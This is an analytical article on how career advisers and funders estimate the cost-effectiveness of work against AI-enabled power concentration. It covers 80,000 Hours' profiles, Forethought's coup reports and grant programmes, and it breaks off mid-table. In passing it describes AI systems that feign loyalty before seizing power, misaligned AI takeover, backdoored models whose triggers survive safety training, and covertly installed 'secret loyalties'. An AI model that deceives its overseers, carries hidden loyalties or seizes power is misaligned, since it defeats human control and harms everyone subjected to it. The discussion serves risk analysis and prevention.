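# Cost-effectiveness estimates for reducing the risk of AI-enabled power concentration

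## What goes into a cost-effectiveness estimate for this kind of work?

AI-enabled power concentration would mean a small group of people using AI to gain unchecked power over nearly everyone else. Some researchers, career advisers and funders think this is likely enough, and bad enough, that more people should work on preventing it. But the same people and money could go to preventing pandemics or malaria instead. A cost-effectiveness estimate is an attempt to work out how much good an extra dollar or year of work would do here, so that it can be compared with those alternatives. Nobody can measure this directly because the event has never happened, so people who make these estimates split the question into parts they can debate: how likely the outcome is, how bad it would be, how much others already do about it, and how much more work could change.

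### The outcomes in question

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers and lists the world problems it thinks most pressing, opens *Extreme power concentration* with an invented scenario. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates AI research, and the US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under one council, on which Apex holds three of nine seats. By 2035 the AI systems of Apex and a second company draft most of the council's proposals and filter the information that reaches everyone else. The executives get their way on every major decision without openly seizing power.

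An AI-enabled coup is a narrower case, in which one person or a small group seizes a state using AI systems in place of human supporters. Forethought's research report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a scenario in which an army rushes to buy robot soldiers as tension with a rival power grows. The robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but their training doesn't specify which comes first. They may therefore carry out an illegal order from the head of state that human soldiers might have refused.

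Entrenchment means making a hold on power last. The extreme case is stable totalitarianism, in which a totalitarian regime lasts for many millennia or forever. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, totalitarian regimes have so far fallen to some mixture of foreign enemies, domestic resistance and succession problems; the Nazis ruled Germany for only 12 years. A dictator who hands his army and surveillance network to an AI system, and instructs it to keep pursuing his goals after he dies, has a way to address the succession problem that no earlier dictator had.

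An estimate should make clear whether it is about a coup, AI-enabled power concentration, or lasting world rule, because these don't always occur together. Power can become concentrated without a coup, as in the Apex example. And a coup in one country isn't enough for AI-enabled power concentration, as 80,000 Hours points out, because no single government today makes all the important decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of a coup somewhere important, a 20% chance that the plotters go on to dominate the world, and a 50% chance that their rule then lasts. The chance of lasting world rule by this route is then 1%, so multiplying the 10% by the badness of a lasting world dictatorship would overstate the stakes tenfold.

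Estimates also need to distinguish human takeovers, in which a person or small group seizes decisive power with the help of AI, from AI takeovers, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals seize it. Some cases could count as either. Forethought describes plotters who stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to share their aims, and who later lose power to those systems. If one estimate counts that case as a human takeover and another counts it as an AI takeover, adding them together double-counts the benefit of preventing it.

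The assessments cover four main routes to AI-enabled power concentration. A head of state might command AI soldiers and officials loyal to him alone. The head of an AI company might train secret loyalties into its systems, which are hidden dispositions to serve one person or group, before armies and ministries start to use them. A few people might keep the strongest systems for themselves, especially after an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast progress once AI systems do the work of improving AI. Finally, one company or country might grow so rich from AI that existing institutions can no longer restrain it.

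### Three factors that multiply

The usual tool for comparing problems as different as this one and malaria is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. Holden Karnofsky first developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the funder Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014, according to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference entry on the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. 80,000 Hours took up that version, under the names scale, solvability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* is its own full statement of the method, and the three factors are:

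- importance: the good done per share of the problem solved
- tractability: the share of the problem solved per proportional increase in effort
- neglectedness: the proportional increase in effort per extra dollar (or per extra person)

Multiplied together, the "share solved" in the first factor cancels against the "share solved" in the second, and the "proportional increase" in the second cancels against the one in the third:

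(good ÷ % solved) × (% solved ÷ % more effort) × (% more effort ÷ extra dollar) = good ÷ extra dollar

Suppose that solving a problem completely would be worth 100 units of good, and that a 10% increase in effort would solve 0.5% of it. If the world has put $10M into the problem so far, an extra $1M is a 10% increase, so it solves 0.5% of the problem and yields 0.5 units. If the world has already put in $100M, the same $1M is only a 1% increase, so it solves 0.05% of the problem and yields 0.05 units. The donor gets a tenth as much for the money, even though the problem is just as bad and a 10% increase in effort would still solve the same share of it.

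Neglectedness is one divided by the current budget, but people disagree about what belongs in that budget. Courts, legislatures, universities and civil society all do things that stop power from concentrating, though hardly any of them do it with AI in mind. 80,000 Hours prefers to count only direct effort, by people deliberately working on the problem, and to account for indirect effort under tractability, because if others have already tried most of the promising ideas for their own reasons, doubling the number of specialists will not solve much more of the problem. Either way of counting works as long as importance, tractability and neglectedness all refer to the same problem. It would be a mistake, for example, to divide the importance of tyranny in general by the budget of the few people who study AI-enabled coups. 80,000 Hours adds that narrowly defined problems tend to score better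 than broad ones, and that a motivated person could make a problem look better or worse by redefining its scope.

Tractability is the hardest of the three to estimate because it concerns the effects of work that nobody has done yet. 80,000 Hours used to score it by qualitative criteria, then redefined it as the share of the problem that doubling resources would solve. It suggested that a doubling might cut the damage by 10% to 100% where progress is easy and by 1% where it is slow. A one-in-ten chance of solving the whole problem counts the same as a certain 10% improvement.

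Tractability can also be negative. 80,000 Hours' *Want to do good?* gives the example of Scared Straight, an American programme that took young offenders into prisons to frighten them off crime. They went on to commit more crimes than similar young people who hadn't taken part. When a project does harm, working on a bigger and more neglected problem makes the product worse, because scale and neglectedness multiply the harm. 80,000 Hours thinks efforts against AI-enabled power concentration could easily backfire too, for instance by giving ambitious people ideas.

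### The next dollar and the average dollar

These estimates concern marginal value, the good done by the next dollar or person, rather than the average across all the dollars and people so far. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) says the words "on the margin" are crucial to what its rankings mean. A problem can rank low because the world already handles much of it well, which doesn't mean the existing work wasn't worth doing. 80,000 Hours says its list would have to be totally different if everyone followed its advice.

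The two values differ because of diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so later work achieves less for the same effort. 80,000 Hours thinks returns to work on a problem most likely diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of effort solves about the same share of the problem, whether from $1M to $2M or from $1bn to $2bn.

With the invented numbers above, logarithmic returns would mean that every doubling of funding solves about 3.6% of the problem and every tenfold increase about 12%. The field's growth from $1M to $10M therefore bought 12 units of good for $9M, or roughly 1.3 units per million dollars. The next million would buy only 0.5 units, so a funder who expected it to match the past average would be too optimistic by a factor of more than two. Growing from $10M to $100M would buy another 12 units, but for $90M.

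But logarithmic returns are an assumption, and it looks weakest in a new field. If the first few researchers have to work out what the problem is before anyone can act on it, the twentieth may well achieve more than the fifth. 80,000 Hours says returns might increase at very small scales, but it is unsure because the first people to look into a problem also find out whether it is worth anyone else's time. Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed a variant of the framework for constant or increasing returns. It replaces neglectedness with "leverage", which is how existing work affects the cost-effectiveness of additional work. According to the EA Forum, the original framework is still appropriate where returns diminish.

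### How 80,000 Hours turned the factors into scores

For some years 80,000 Hours put numbers on all this. The factors differ between problems by factors of thousands, so it used a logarithmic scale on which two extra points mean ten times as much. Scores on such a scale add up where the underlying quantities would multiply. Part of its scoring key looks like this:

| Points | Importance: cut in extinction risk, or gain in the expected value of the future, from solving the whole problem | Neglectedness: direct spending per year | Tractability: share solved by doubling direct effort |
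|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | – | – |
| 14 | 1% | – | – |
| 12 | 0.1% | $100,000 or less | – |
| 10 | 0.01% | $1M | – |
| 8 | 0.001% | $10M | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | $100M | 10% |
| 4 | 0.00001% | $1bn | 1% |

Most of the case for preventing a lasting dictatorship rests on the second half of the importance column, "the expected value of the future", because such a regime need not kill everyone. That value is far harder to agree on than a death toll. 80,000 Hours takes a longtermist view, which gives great weight to effects on future generations. On that view, a regime that might last for millennia scores very high even if it is unlikely. For people who weigh things differently, 80,000 Hours also offers measures in economic output and healthy years of life, but it warns that the exchange rates between them are extremely uncertain.

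To illustrate the key, suppose that solving a problem would raise the expected value of the future by 1% (14 points), that 100 people work on it full time (8 points, the same as for $10M a year), and that doubling their number would solve 1% of it (4 points). The total is 26 points. Calculated directly, the gain is 1% of 1%, divided among 100 new people, or 0.0001% per person. This agrees with 80,000 Hours' conversion, in which 28 points correspond to a 0.001% cut in existential risk per extra person and 24 points to a 0.00001% cut. If 1,000 people already worked on the problem, the total would fall to 24 points.

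80,000 Hours never relied heavily on these totals. When two problems' scores differed by four points, a factor of 100, it was reasonably confident that the higher-scoring problem was more pressing, but it treated a difference of three points or less as a closer call. It also did not believe the largest differences the method produced, of around 10,000 times, because a very high score may be the result of an unnoticed mistake. The lowest tractability score, zero, stands for solving 0.01% of a problem, so the scoring key has no way to represent work that makes things worse, which is a relevant limitation for this problem.

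80,000 Hours no longer ranks problems by these scores. Arden, its website director, said in a forum discussion that the rough calculations behind them were not really driving the organisation's views and that the results suggested a misleading precision. She said the three factors still substantially shape the ranking. The scoring key remains online, and the profile of stable totalitarianism still links to an explanation of how 80,000 Hours tries to score problems numerically, so readers can easily assume that each rating is based on an unpublished number.

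### Ratings, and dollars per basis point

A rating is now closer to an editorial judgement. Arden described surveys of staff and outside advisers, a lot of internal discussion, and one person who decides how to combine it all, starting from the previous list and using no formula. The profile of extreme power concentration discusses scale, neglectedness and solvability in prose and arrives at a priority level. A rating of this kind can include considerations that nobody knows how to quantify, but it has no units, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the top problem is twice or fifty times as good a use of money as the fifth, or at what price a grant stops being worthwhile.

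A quantitative model estimates the cost of reducing the risk, often in dollars per basis point (one hundredth of a percentage point) of absolute risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of AI-enabled power concentration is 5% and that a $100M programme would reduce that risk by 1% in relative terms. The absolute reduction is 0.05 percentage points, or five basis points, at a cost of $20M per basis point. If the chance were only 0.5%, the same relative reduction would remove half a basis point, at $200M per basis point. The calculation has no separate term for neglectedness because a direct estimate of what $100M would achieve must already account for what others are doing.

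The cost per basis point of risk reduction doesn't account for how bad the outcome is. Reducing extinction risk by a basis point is worth the same as reducing the risk of AI-enabled power concentration by a basis point only if the two outcomes are equally bad. If lasting rule by a small group would destroy half as much value as extinction (another invented figure), then spending $20M per basis point to prevent it is as cost-effective as spending $40M per basis point to prevent extinction.

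## What have career advisers and researchers concluded?

Since 2022, 80,000 Hours has written four profiles of this problem or a closely related one. It rated the first two, on stable totalitarianism, "sometimes recommended". It gave the latest, on extreme power concentration, its top rating, "highest priority". The rating rose mostly because 80,000 Hours began assessing a broader danger, not because it found the original danger much more likely than it first thought.

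### From stable totalitarianism to power grabs

80,000 Hours' short 2022 profile takes most of its argument from the economist Bryan Caplan's 2008 essay "The totalitarian threat". Caplan thought that when new leaders relaxed totalitarian systems, as Khrushchev did after Stalin, they did so partly because of news that people lived much better elsewhere. Under a totalitarian world government there would be no freer country to compare with, so Caplan worried most about states merging into larger unions for fear of climate change or engineered pandemics. 80,000 Hours thought AI was only one of several technologies that might help a dictator, alongside better lie detectors and longer lifespans. It wanted more research, but wasn't sure what work on the AI side would look like.

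80,000 Hours thought a perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction and knew of nobody working full time to prevent one. It still gave the problem a middling rating because it knew of fewer good opportunities to work on it than on its top problems. It also thought the risk was much lower than Caplan's estimate of a 5% chance, over the next 1,000 years, of a world totalitarian government that lasts a thousand years or more. It objected that most long-lasting regimes wouldn't be truly perpetual, so the two weren't quite discussing the same event.

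In a much longer profile from 2024, Stephen Clare argued that most, and possibly all, plausible routes to stable totalitarianism involve advanced AI. In his account, a totalitarian regime has to emerge, then dominate all or much of the world, and then entrench itself indefinitely. He could point to precedents for the first two steps. V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, counts about half the world's countries as autocracies, and the British Empire at its peak held about a quarter of the world's land. No regime has come close to the third step, so he based his case for it on what AI could do for a dictator.

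The rating stayed the same, but 80,000 Hours now gave low probability as the only reason to think the problem might not be among the very most important. A rough calculation in the profile put the chance below 1%. Clare added that this was partly because he expected the rest of the world to resist. The low figure is therefore a weaker argument against working on the problem than it seems, because it assumes resistance from some of the same people who are deciding whether to work on it.

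80,000 Hours shifted its focus in April 2025 with *AI-enabled power grabs*, a brief profile that is mainly about how people might seize power with AI and much less about how long they could keep it. It considers secret loyalties, military coups, and political leaders who might use AI surveillance to crush every challenger. The profile contains no probability estimate, but it does include technical evidence that the earlier profiles lacked. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had trained models to behave normally until a secret trigger made them hostile, and the triggers could survive standard safety training. The researchers weren't testing for secret loyalties, but 80,000 Hours took the result as a sign that someone might be able to install them.

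The April profile also suggests more specific actions. For example, AI companies could monitor how their own staff use their systems, and armies could require several people to authorise extreme actions. This helps explain the change in rating, because a lack of good opportunities had counted against stable totalitarianism from the start.

80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, from June 2025, explained why power grabs now stood near the top of its list. The organisation wanted to focus on the scenarios it considered most severe and urgent, and to include cases in which a small group gains dangerous control without becoming totalitarian. It wasn't sure how likely or how severe power grabs would be, but so few people worked on them that it thought they might be even more important to work on than AI takeover. However, it thought the problem might look less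 pressing once more people had studied it, and that power grabs might not add much danger of their own if the world dealt properly with the other problems on the list.

None of this contradicts Clare's estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that a small group has a 5% chance of gaining unchecked power, and that such a group would then have a one in ten chance of building a totalitarian regime that lasts for millennia. The chance of stable totalitarianism by this route is 0.5%, which is still below 1%. The other 4.5% covers shorter or milder outcomes, and how much those matter depends on one's values. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the next profile, told 80,000 Hours in an interview that she is sceptical of claims that anything will last forever, and that one can care about extreme power concentration even if it lasts only a hundred years, or ten. Someone who cares mainly about the very long run would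 give a ten-year dictatorship far less weight, unless it did permanent damage.

### How the latest profile reaches a top rating

Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, first drafted a profile of AI-enabled coups. She widened it into "Extreme power concentration" (December 2025), partly because she had come to care more about other dynamics and partly because she thought "coups" would invite political fights. The wider profile gives much more room to what she calls epistemic interference, where people can't understand what is happening, because someone misleads them or events move too fast, and so fail to coordinate against it. For example, voters might ask their AI advisers about a merger between the two largest AI companies, and the advice might favour the companies that built the advisers.

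On scale, Hadshar considers some of the mechanisms "decently likely", especially AI replacing human workers and one developer pulling far ahead of the rest. She cites a survey of AI researchers whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. The median respondent also put a 20% chance on explosive progress within two years of human-level AI. These forecasts are about the technology and don't cover who would control it or whether courts, voters and rival companies would stop them, so the step from widespread automation to unchecked power rests on argument.

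Part of that argument is a comparison with AI takeover, which 80,000 Hours ranks first. If misaligned AI systems could seize power, people who control AI systems might be able to seize it in similar ways. This should carry a lot of weight with readers who already accept the case for worrying about AI takeover, but little with others.

In judging how bad the outcome would be, Hadshar puts a fair amount of weight on the common-sense view that handing the future to a handful of people is wrong. She calls her more specific arguments, about tyranny and about missing out on better futures, more brittle. She doesn't multiply a probability by an amount of harm, but she concludes that the chance is high enough to be very concerning.

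The case that the problem is neglected is firmer. Hadshar knows of only a few dozen people working on it, and even fewer who do so full time. She thinks wider work against ordinary concentrations of power helps, but she told 80,000 Hours that she doesn't expect people who work on competition law or inequality to start auditing AI models for secret loyalties or making sure that government AI systems obey the law.

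There is no numerical estimate of how solvable the problem is. So few people have tried to solve it that nobody knows yet what works. After considering reasons for optimism and pessimism, Hadshar concludes only that the problem isn't clearly impossible to solve and that some useful things can be done already.

It may seem odd to give a problem the top rating without knowing how tractable it is, but uncertain tractability isn't the same as low tractability. Suppose there is a one in three chance that doubling the effort would solve 3% of the problem, and a two in three chance that it would achieve nothing. On average a doubling solves 1%, exactly as it would for a problem where everyone was sure of the 1%. Now suppose that 30 people work on the first problem and 3,000 on the second. Thirty newcomers are enough to double the first field, while the second needs 3,000, so each newcomer to the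 smaller field solves about 100 times as large a share of the problem. (All of these numbers are invented.)

Hadshar reasons similarly in the interview, saying that AI-enabled power concentration is so much more neglected than extinction from AI that it could be a hundredth as important and still be competitive. This is true if power concentration really is about a hundred times more neglected and doubling the effort on each problem would solve a similar share of it. If power concentration were only ten times more neglected, it would have to be at least a tenth as important.

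The rating also depends on an attitude to uncertainty that not everyone shares. 80,000 Hours goes by expected value, so it is open to problems where it is very unclear what to do, or whether working on them has much impact at all. It counts this openness among the most important and controversial factors behind its list, and acknowledges that others think it is better to work where they can be more confident of doing good. Someone who holds that view could agree with Hadshar about every fact and still rank power concentration much lower.

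Expected value must also include the chance of doing harm. In the example above, suppose the two in three chance of achieving nothing is really a one in three chance of achieving nothing and a one in three chance of making the problem 3% worse. The expected value is then zero, however few people work on the problem.

80,000 Hours had kept power concentration at its top rating as of September 2026. In March 2026, the problem was second on its list, behind power-seeking AI and ahead of engineered pandemics. The exact position probably doesn't mean much, since 80,000 Hours is pretty sure that its ordering is wrong in at least some ways and labels the profile "exploratory".

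### A top priority that most people shouldn't work on

In the profile, Hadshar thinks most people should bear the risk in mind for now but not work on it directly, which is unusual advice for a problem with this rating. But for people who are well placed to work on it, Hadshar thinks doing so is "pretty likely" to be their best option.

One reason is that there aren't many jobs in the area, and she isn't yet confident about directing lots of people towards any particular project. The other is that clumsy work could backfire. Publicity might give ambitious people ideas and start a scramble in which everyone tries to seize power first because they expect someone else to. Some measures might also shift the danger from one group to another. Government oversight of AI companies, for example, makes it harder for a chief executive to seize power but easier for officials to do so. In her interview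 with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar also described how a well-intentioned company might build a secret loyalty into its AI systems so that it could switch them off if a government tried to seize power with them. Auditors who removed all secret loyalties would remove that check too.

Bearing the risk in mind takes very little effort, and it is most useful for people who already work at AI companies or on AI policy. Their decisions often affect who ends up with power, even when the decisions are about something else. For instance, someone drafting a contract between an AI company and an army might notice that the contract would leave a single official in control of the system.

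Hadshar suggests that people who lack good judgement about sensitive topics, and have nobody with good judgement to give them feedback, should probably work on something other than AI-enabled power concentration. She also thinks the work suits only some temperaments, because researchers can't publish everything they believe. She prefers work that a plotter would find hard to use, such as alignment audits and transparency rules, to detailed accounts of how a coup might go. As a non-technical writer, she worries little about giving the head of an AI company a clever technical idea, but she might notice something that the head of a state with little AI of its own had missed.

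This makes the rating harder to turn into a number. 80,000 Hours says its list contains the issues where additional people can have the greatest positive impact, yet it would rather most additional people didn't work on this problem directly. Both can be true if impact depends greatly on who the extra person is. 80,000 Hours says that a better-fitting opportunity may well give someone 100 times the impact. An estimate for "the next person" would then average over a few people who might do a great deal of good and many who would do nothing or some harm. A funder would learn more from an estimate for a specific kind of project done by people with a specific background.

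### Hadshar's own doubts, and her readers'

When she announced the profile, Hadshar asked readers not to treat it as an authoritative or consensus view. People who worry about power concentration disagree about which version to worry about. Some fear rule by one person or a few, and others would also include unchecked power held by hundreds or thousands of people. Some expect deliberate plots, while others think economic forces could empower a few people who never aimed for it. Those who expect a plot disagree about whether the plotter will run an AI company or a country.

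These disagreements matter for cost-effectiveness because many projects help with only one version of the risk. A project that reduces the risk from deliberate plots by 10% cuts the total risk by 5% if plots make up half of it, but by only 1% if they make up a tenth. Hadshar wants more analysis of which version matters most. In the meantime, she favours work that helps with several, such as transparency about who is using which AI capabilities.

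She had two other doubts about her own case. She found surprisingly little research on epistemic interference, though she suspects it may be extremely important, since a society that can't make sense of events will probably lose every other struggle. She also said her main reasons for thinking concentrated power is bad are common sense and a dislike of the idea of a universe with one dominant actor, which she called "very woolly". When the account of the harm is woolly and tractability is unknown, a rating depends heavily on neglectedness, the one factor that people can count.

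Several readers also objected. One complained that Hadshar's list of possible measures left out what he considered the best one, a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) until people know how to make it safe. Someone answered that power could become dangerously concentrated before AI reached that level, so a ban might have to cover less capable systems and start fairly soon. The reply was that a ban on superintelligence would need to cover something like human-level AI anyway, because such systems could set off an intelligence explosion.

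The omission could substantially change an estimate. If governments enforced a ban, it might remove much of the risk at once, so even a small chance of bringing one about could be worth more than most of the measures Hadshar lists. But campaigning for a ban might achieve nothing, and an institution strong enough to enforce one worldwide would itself hold a lot of power, which is close to what Caplan feared in 2008.

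Another reader argued that some concentration of power is necessary. If advanced AI makes terrible weapons easy to design, someone has to stop the strongest systems from spreading, which takes a near monopoly on them. On this view, distributing those systems widely would be a mistake, and the useful work would be giving more people a say over the few that exist. Hadshar's proposal already goes some way towards this by sharing the best capabilities widely only where that is safe, and otherwise giving access to several trusted parties, such as Congress and auditors.

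Some readers disagreed about how serious the problem is. One was hardly worried, because a ruler with the resources of a galaxy would soon run out of selfish uses for them and could easily be generous. Someone else pointed out that most people today do very little for the distant poor. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving thought the risk was at least as great as that of AI takeover and hoped ten times as many people would be doing useful work on it by 2027. The grantmaker expected the first 50 people to have a rough time, because so much of the early work is figuring out what the problem is. If so, this may be one of the new fields where returns increase at first, in which case the standard formula would undervalue the first people to join.

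### Are coups as important as AI takeover?

Tom Davidson, also of Forethought, wrote a report on AI-enabled coups with Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar. When he announced it, he called the risk comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected.

Davidson's main reason for calling the two risks "comparable in importance" is that they could happen in very similar ways. In both cases, AI systems come to run much of the army, the government and AI research, and the main difference is whose goals they then serve. He thinks someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the United States, or whichever country leads in AI. He has also argued that one person ruling the world might be even worse than an AI takeover.

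The similarity is a good reason to think that if one of these is possible, the other is too, but not that they are equally likely. An AI takeover requires systems with the wrong goals and can happen without any human wanting it, while a coup requires a person who wants it and systems that reliably do what that person asks. Hadshar notes in her profile that people who fear AI might turn on them will be less willing to attempt a coup with it. Better alignment could therefore make AI takeovers less likely and coups more likely. Calling the risks "comparable" also assumes that a coup in a leading country has a good chance of growing into something global.

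The claim that human takeover is "much more neglected" is easier to support, because it mostly requires counting the people who work on each problem. Davidson relies heavily on it, saying that even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, neglectedness would still make for a strong case. At that ratio, if the two are equally likely and equally tractable, and returns are logarithmic, an extra person does at least as much good working on human takeover as on AI takeover when the human takeover field is at least ten times smaller.

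However, Davidson also points out that many of the same measures help against both coups and AI takeover. Alignment audits can find loyalties that a human planted as well as goals that a system developed by accident. Security against tampering, transparency about capabilities and monitoring for suspicious behaviour are also useful in both cases. This overlap makes the measures more valuable, because a funder can reduce both risks with the same money. But it also means coups are less neglected than they appear from the head count, because people who develop audits to prevent AI takeover also reduce the risk of coups without being counted as working on them.

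80,000 Hours' preferred method would account for this under tractability. The size of the correction should depend on how much coup prevention needs its own specialists. Such specialists seem more necessary for rules about who may give orders to military AI systems than for audits.

### How independent are these judgements?

These assessments come from a small group of connected people and organizations. The April 2025 profile draws largely on the coups report, which Hadshar co-wrote. She later wrote the December profile, with help from Davidson and others. 80,000 Hours says it draws mainly on the work of researchers and advisers, and gives Forethought and Coefficient Giving as examples. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Benjamin Todd writes that Will MacAskill cofounded 80,000 Hours with him and established Forethought, a research group. Forethought also runs the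 form that readers of the December profile can use to express interest in working on the problem.

So the coups report, the two profiles from 2025 and the high ranking are closer to one line of research than to four separate opinions. They may still be right. When only a few dozen people work on a subject, anyone who knows enough to write a good profile is likely to be one of them. But those people also tend to be ones who already thought the problem was important, so agreement among several of them shouldn't by itself make a reader much more confident.

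Members of the circle disagree with one another. Hadshar puts more weight than Davidson does on dynamics other than power grabs. She suspects that power grabs will often come late, in a world so changed that safeguards designed for today's government no longer apply. If she had to pick one area, it would be work on people's ability to understand events. Researchers who study gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose power to AI systems without any coup, told her that it was arbitrary to separate human rule from AI rule, and she partly agrees. These disputes are mostly about what to work on within the problem, so they don't establish whether it should rank above pandemics.

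Small Wars Journal (2026), an online publication about irregular warfare, reposted the 80,000 Hours list in January 2026 with extreme power concentration in second place. The repost adds no independent support for the ranking, which is still 80,000 Hours' judgement.

Caplan, a more useful outside source, opposes politically integrating countries into larger unions, whereas 80,000 Hours thinks some increase in global cooperation is probably worth the risk because it could help prevent other catastrophes. Two people could therefore agree that lasting tyranny is a serious danger and still fund projects that work against each other.

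## How much is already being done, and what have funders published?

The high rating for AI-enabled power concentration depends largely on how few people work on it, and there is little published evidence for that. 80,000 Hours counted a few dozen people and, as of September 2025, knew of one public round of grants in the area, worth $4M. It said more money was available privately but did not say how much.

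It also lists six organisations that have researched the problem or taken an interest in it: Forethought, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, the Institute for Law & AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Life Foundation. Several mostly do other things, so the head count depends on how one counts someone who works on the problem one day a week.

In a newer article for 80,000 Hours, *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, Qureshi (2026) estimated that only a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI, a wider field than power concentration. If "a few dozen" means 24 to 60 and "a few thousand" means 2,000 to 5,000, the wider field is roughly 30 to 200 times as large. Hadshar argued that power concentration could be a hundredth as important as extinction from AI and still compete, which requires a ratio of about 100. That is within the range, but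 so is a ratio of 30, and the few thousand don't all work on extinction.

### The $4M programme

The round of grants is almost certainly *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, which matches it in subject and size and was run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to steer technology away from large-scale risks. The institute took applications in 2024, offered up to $4M in total, and expected to give each project $100,000 to $500,000 over up to three years. It has since made 13 awards.

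The institute argued that AI is on course to concentrate wealth, control of the media and political authority, and that this would be irreversible. It worried about governments with near-total surveillance, companies more powerful than elected governments, and AI systems that take power for themselves. It didn't put a probability on any of these or estimate how much of the risk its funding would remove. Reviewers were to judge proposals by their relevance and expected impact. On neglectedness, part of the institute's initial goal was to find out who was working on the problem.

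The projects vary a lot. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists will investigate how AI developers gain influence in politics and the military. The news organisations CalMatters and The Markup will track AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions. Formation Research will try to forecast how likely power structures are to become permanently fixed. The Institute for Security and Technology, with the Institute for Law & AI, will work out when US agencies should weigh national security in competition cases about AI. OpenMined will build a system that pays data owners for each query that uses their data.

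The Future of Life Institute's grant page *Institute for Security and Technology* (2025) lists a grant of $242,981, probably for the project on competition cases. If the Future of Life Institute spent the full $4M on 13 projects, the average would be about $308,000.

Only some of this is strictly work on AI-enabled power concentration. Formation Research's forecasts bear directly on entrenchment, but paying data owners would do little to stop a coup. The money may also be spread over three years, which would be about $1.3M a year. So $4M a year is probably too high an estimate of what the programme spends on the problem.

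The $4M figure is probably too low for the field as a whole. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives a 2026 budget of $4.1M for about 13 full-time staff, or $5.1M for about 16 if donors gave enough. Forethought also works on other subjects, such as space governance and the character of AI systems, but its budget gives a rough cost of about $317,000 per person. At that cost, 36 people would need $5.7M a year if each spent half their time on power concentration, or $11.4M if they all worked on it full-time. (The 36 and the half are invented.) Using $4M in the three-factor formula may therefore make the problem look up to three times as neglected as it is.

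### What other funders have published

Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, made a fuller case in its 2026 *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*. It argued that a small group could gain control over everyone else that lasts for many generations. It thought hard-to-reverse steps in that direction could plausibly happen within five years, though it admitted it lacked detailed forecasts. It said the problem might be among the most important and neglected of our time, and one of its programme officers repeated this in a forum announcement, *New RFP on extreme power concentration*.

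Longview thought progress was possible on training AI systems to follow the law, but it was much less hopeful about influencing how authoritarian governments use AI. It didn't put numbers on these judgements.

Longview expected typical grants to be $100,000 to $2M a year and to last 6 to 18 months, across twelve areas that range from detecting secret loyalties to building data centres in democracies. Applications closed in July 2026, and there doesn't yet seem to be a public list of awards. Longview names cost-effectiveness as a criterion, meaning that a high budget needs a high expected impact to justify it, but it doesn't set a price per basis point or publish an estimate of what its own grants will achieve.

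The two funders define the scope of the problem differently. The Future of Life Institute discouraged proposals that would only strengthen existing checks on power, because it wanted ideas that address what AI changes. Longview Philanthropy is willing to fund defences that aren't specific to AI, as long as they would help against extreme concentration of power, but it excludes work on existing inequality or general AI safety. A project to strengthen legislative oversight of the army might therefore count as direct effort for Longview but not for the institute.

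Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, described its approach to AI governance in a *Request for proposals*. Power concentration is not one of the six subject areas, though a proposal on law, company policy or threat modelling could address it. The funder's first grants are usually $200,000 to $2M a year. It too has a cost-effectiveness criterion, but it mostly waits until an application has passed the first stage to assess whether the budget is reasonable for the planned work. The request lists Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and Founders Pledge among other funders interested in some of the same topics.

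Both Coefficient Giving and Longview have evaluated Forethought and recommend it to donors. On the funding platform Manifund, Zach Freitas-Groff of Longview praises Forethought's team and its influence on how AI companies think about coups. He calls its broader question, how to make sure advanced AI leads to good outcomes, "crucial but neglected". Donors can reasonably give some weight to this testimonial from someone who knows the field, but it doesn't show how Forethought compares with a group that works on pandemics.

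The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a more quantitative process. A group of recommenders and the funder, Jaan Tallinn, estimate the marginal utility of a grant to each organisation, and the recommended sums are based on those estimates. For example, a recommender might think that the first $100,000 to one group is worth 10 units and the next $100,000 only 4, while each $100,000 to another group is worth 6. The best way to split $200,000 would then be $100,000 to each group.

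But units like these only have to be consistent within one round. Tallinn can use them to choose between grants even if they don't measure how much a grant would reduce the risk of a coup. The fund appears to have recommended $1.11M to applications that target only "freedom". That category probably overlaps with power concentration, but the figure doesn't measure spending on it.

### Which spending should count?

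The total is hard to estimate because some organisations do several kinds of work. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds, runs on a $36M grant. 80,000 Hours lists Redwood as a relevant organisation. Counting the whole grant as work on power concentration would raise the total from $4M to $40M, but counting none of it would leave out research that probably helps.

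Grants and budgets overlap too. When a donor gives Forethought $1M on Longview's advice, a total that includes both the grant and Forethought's budget counts that $1M twice.

In his 2024 profile of stable totalitarianism for 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare considered much broader ways to count spending. He didn't know of anyone who worked entirely on that problem, but he guessed that the many institutes defending democracy spend a total of $10M to $100M a year on it. Because nearly every country would want to stop a totalitarian superpower, he suggested that perhaps a large part of NATO countries' military spending, which totaled almost $1.2 trillion in 2023, should also count.

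If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to existing spending, as it does with logarithmic returns, the choice makes an enormous difference:

| What counts as existing effort | Spending | Value of an extra dollar, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| The one public grant programme | $4M | 1 |
| Democracy institutes, low estimate | $10M | 1/2.5 |
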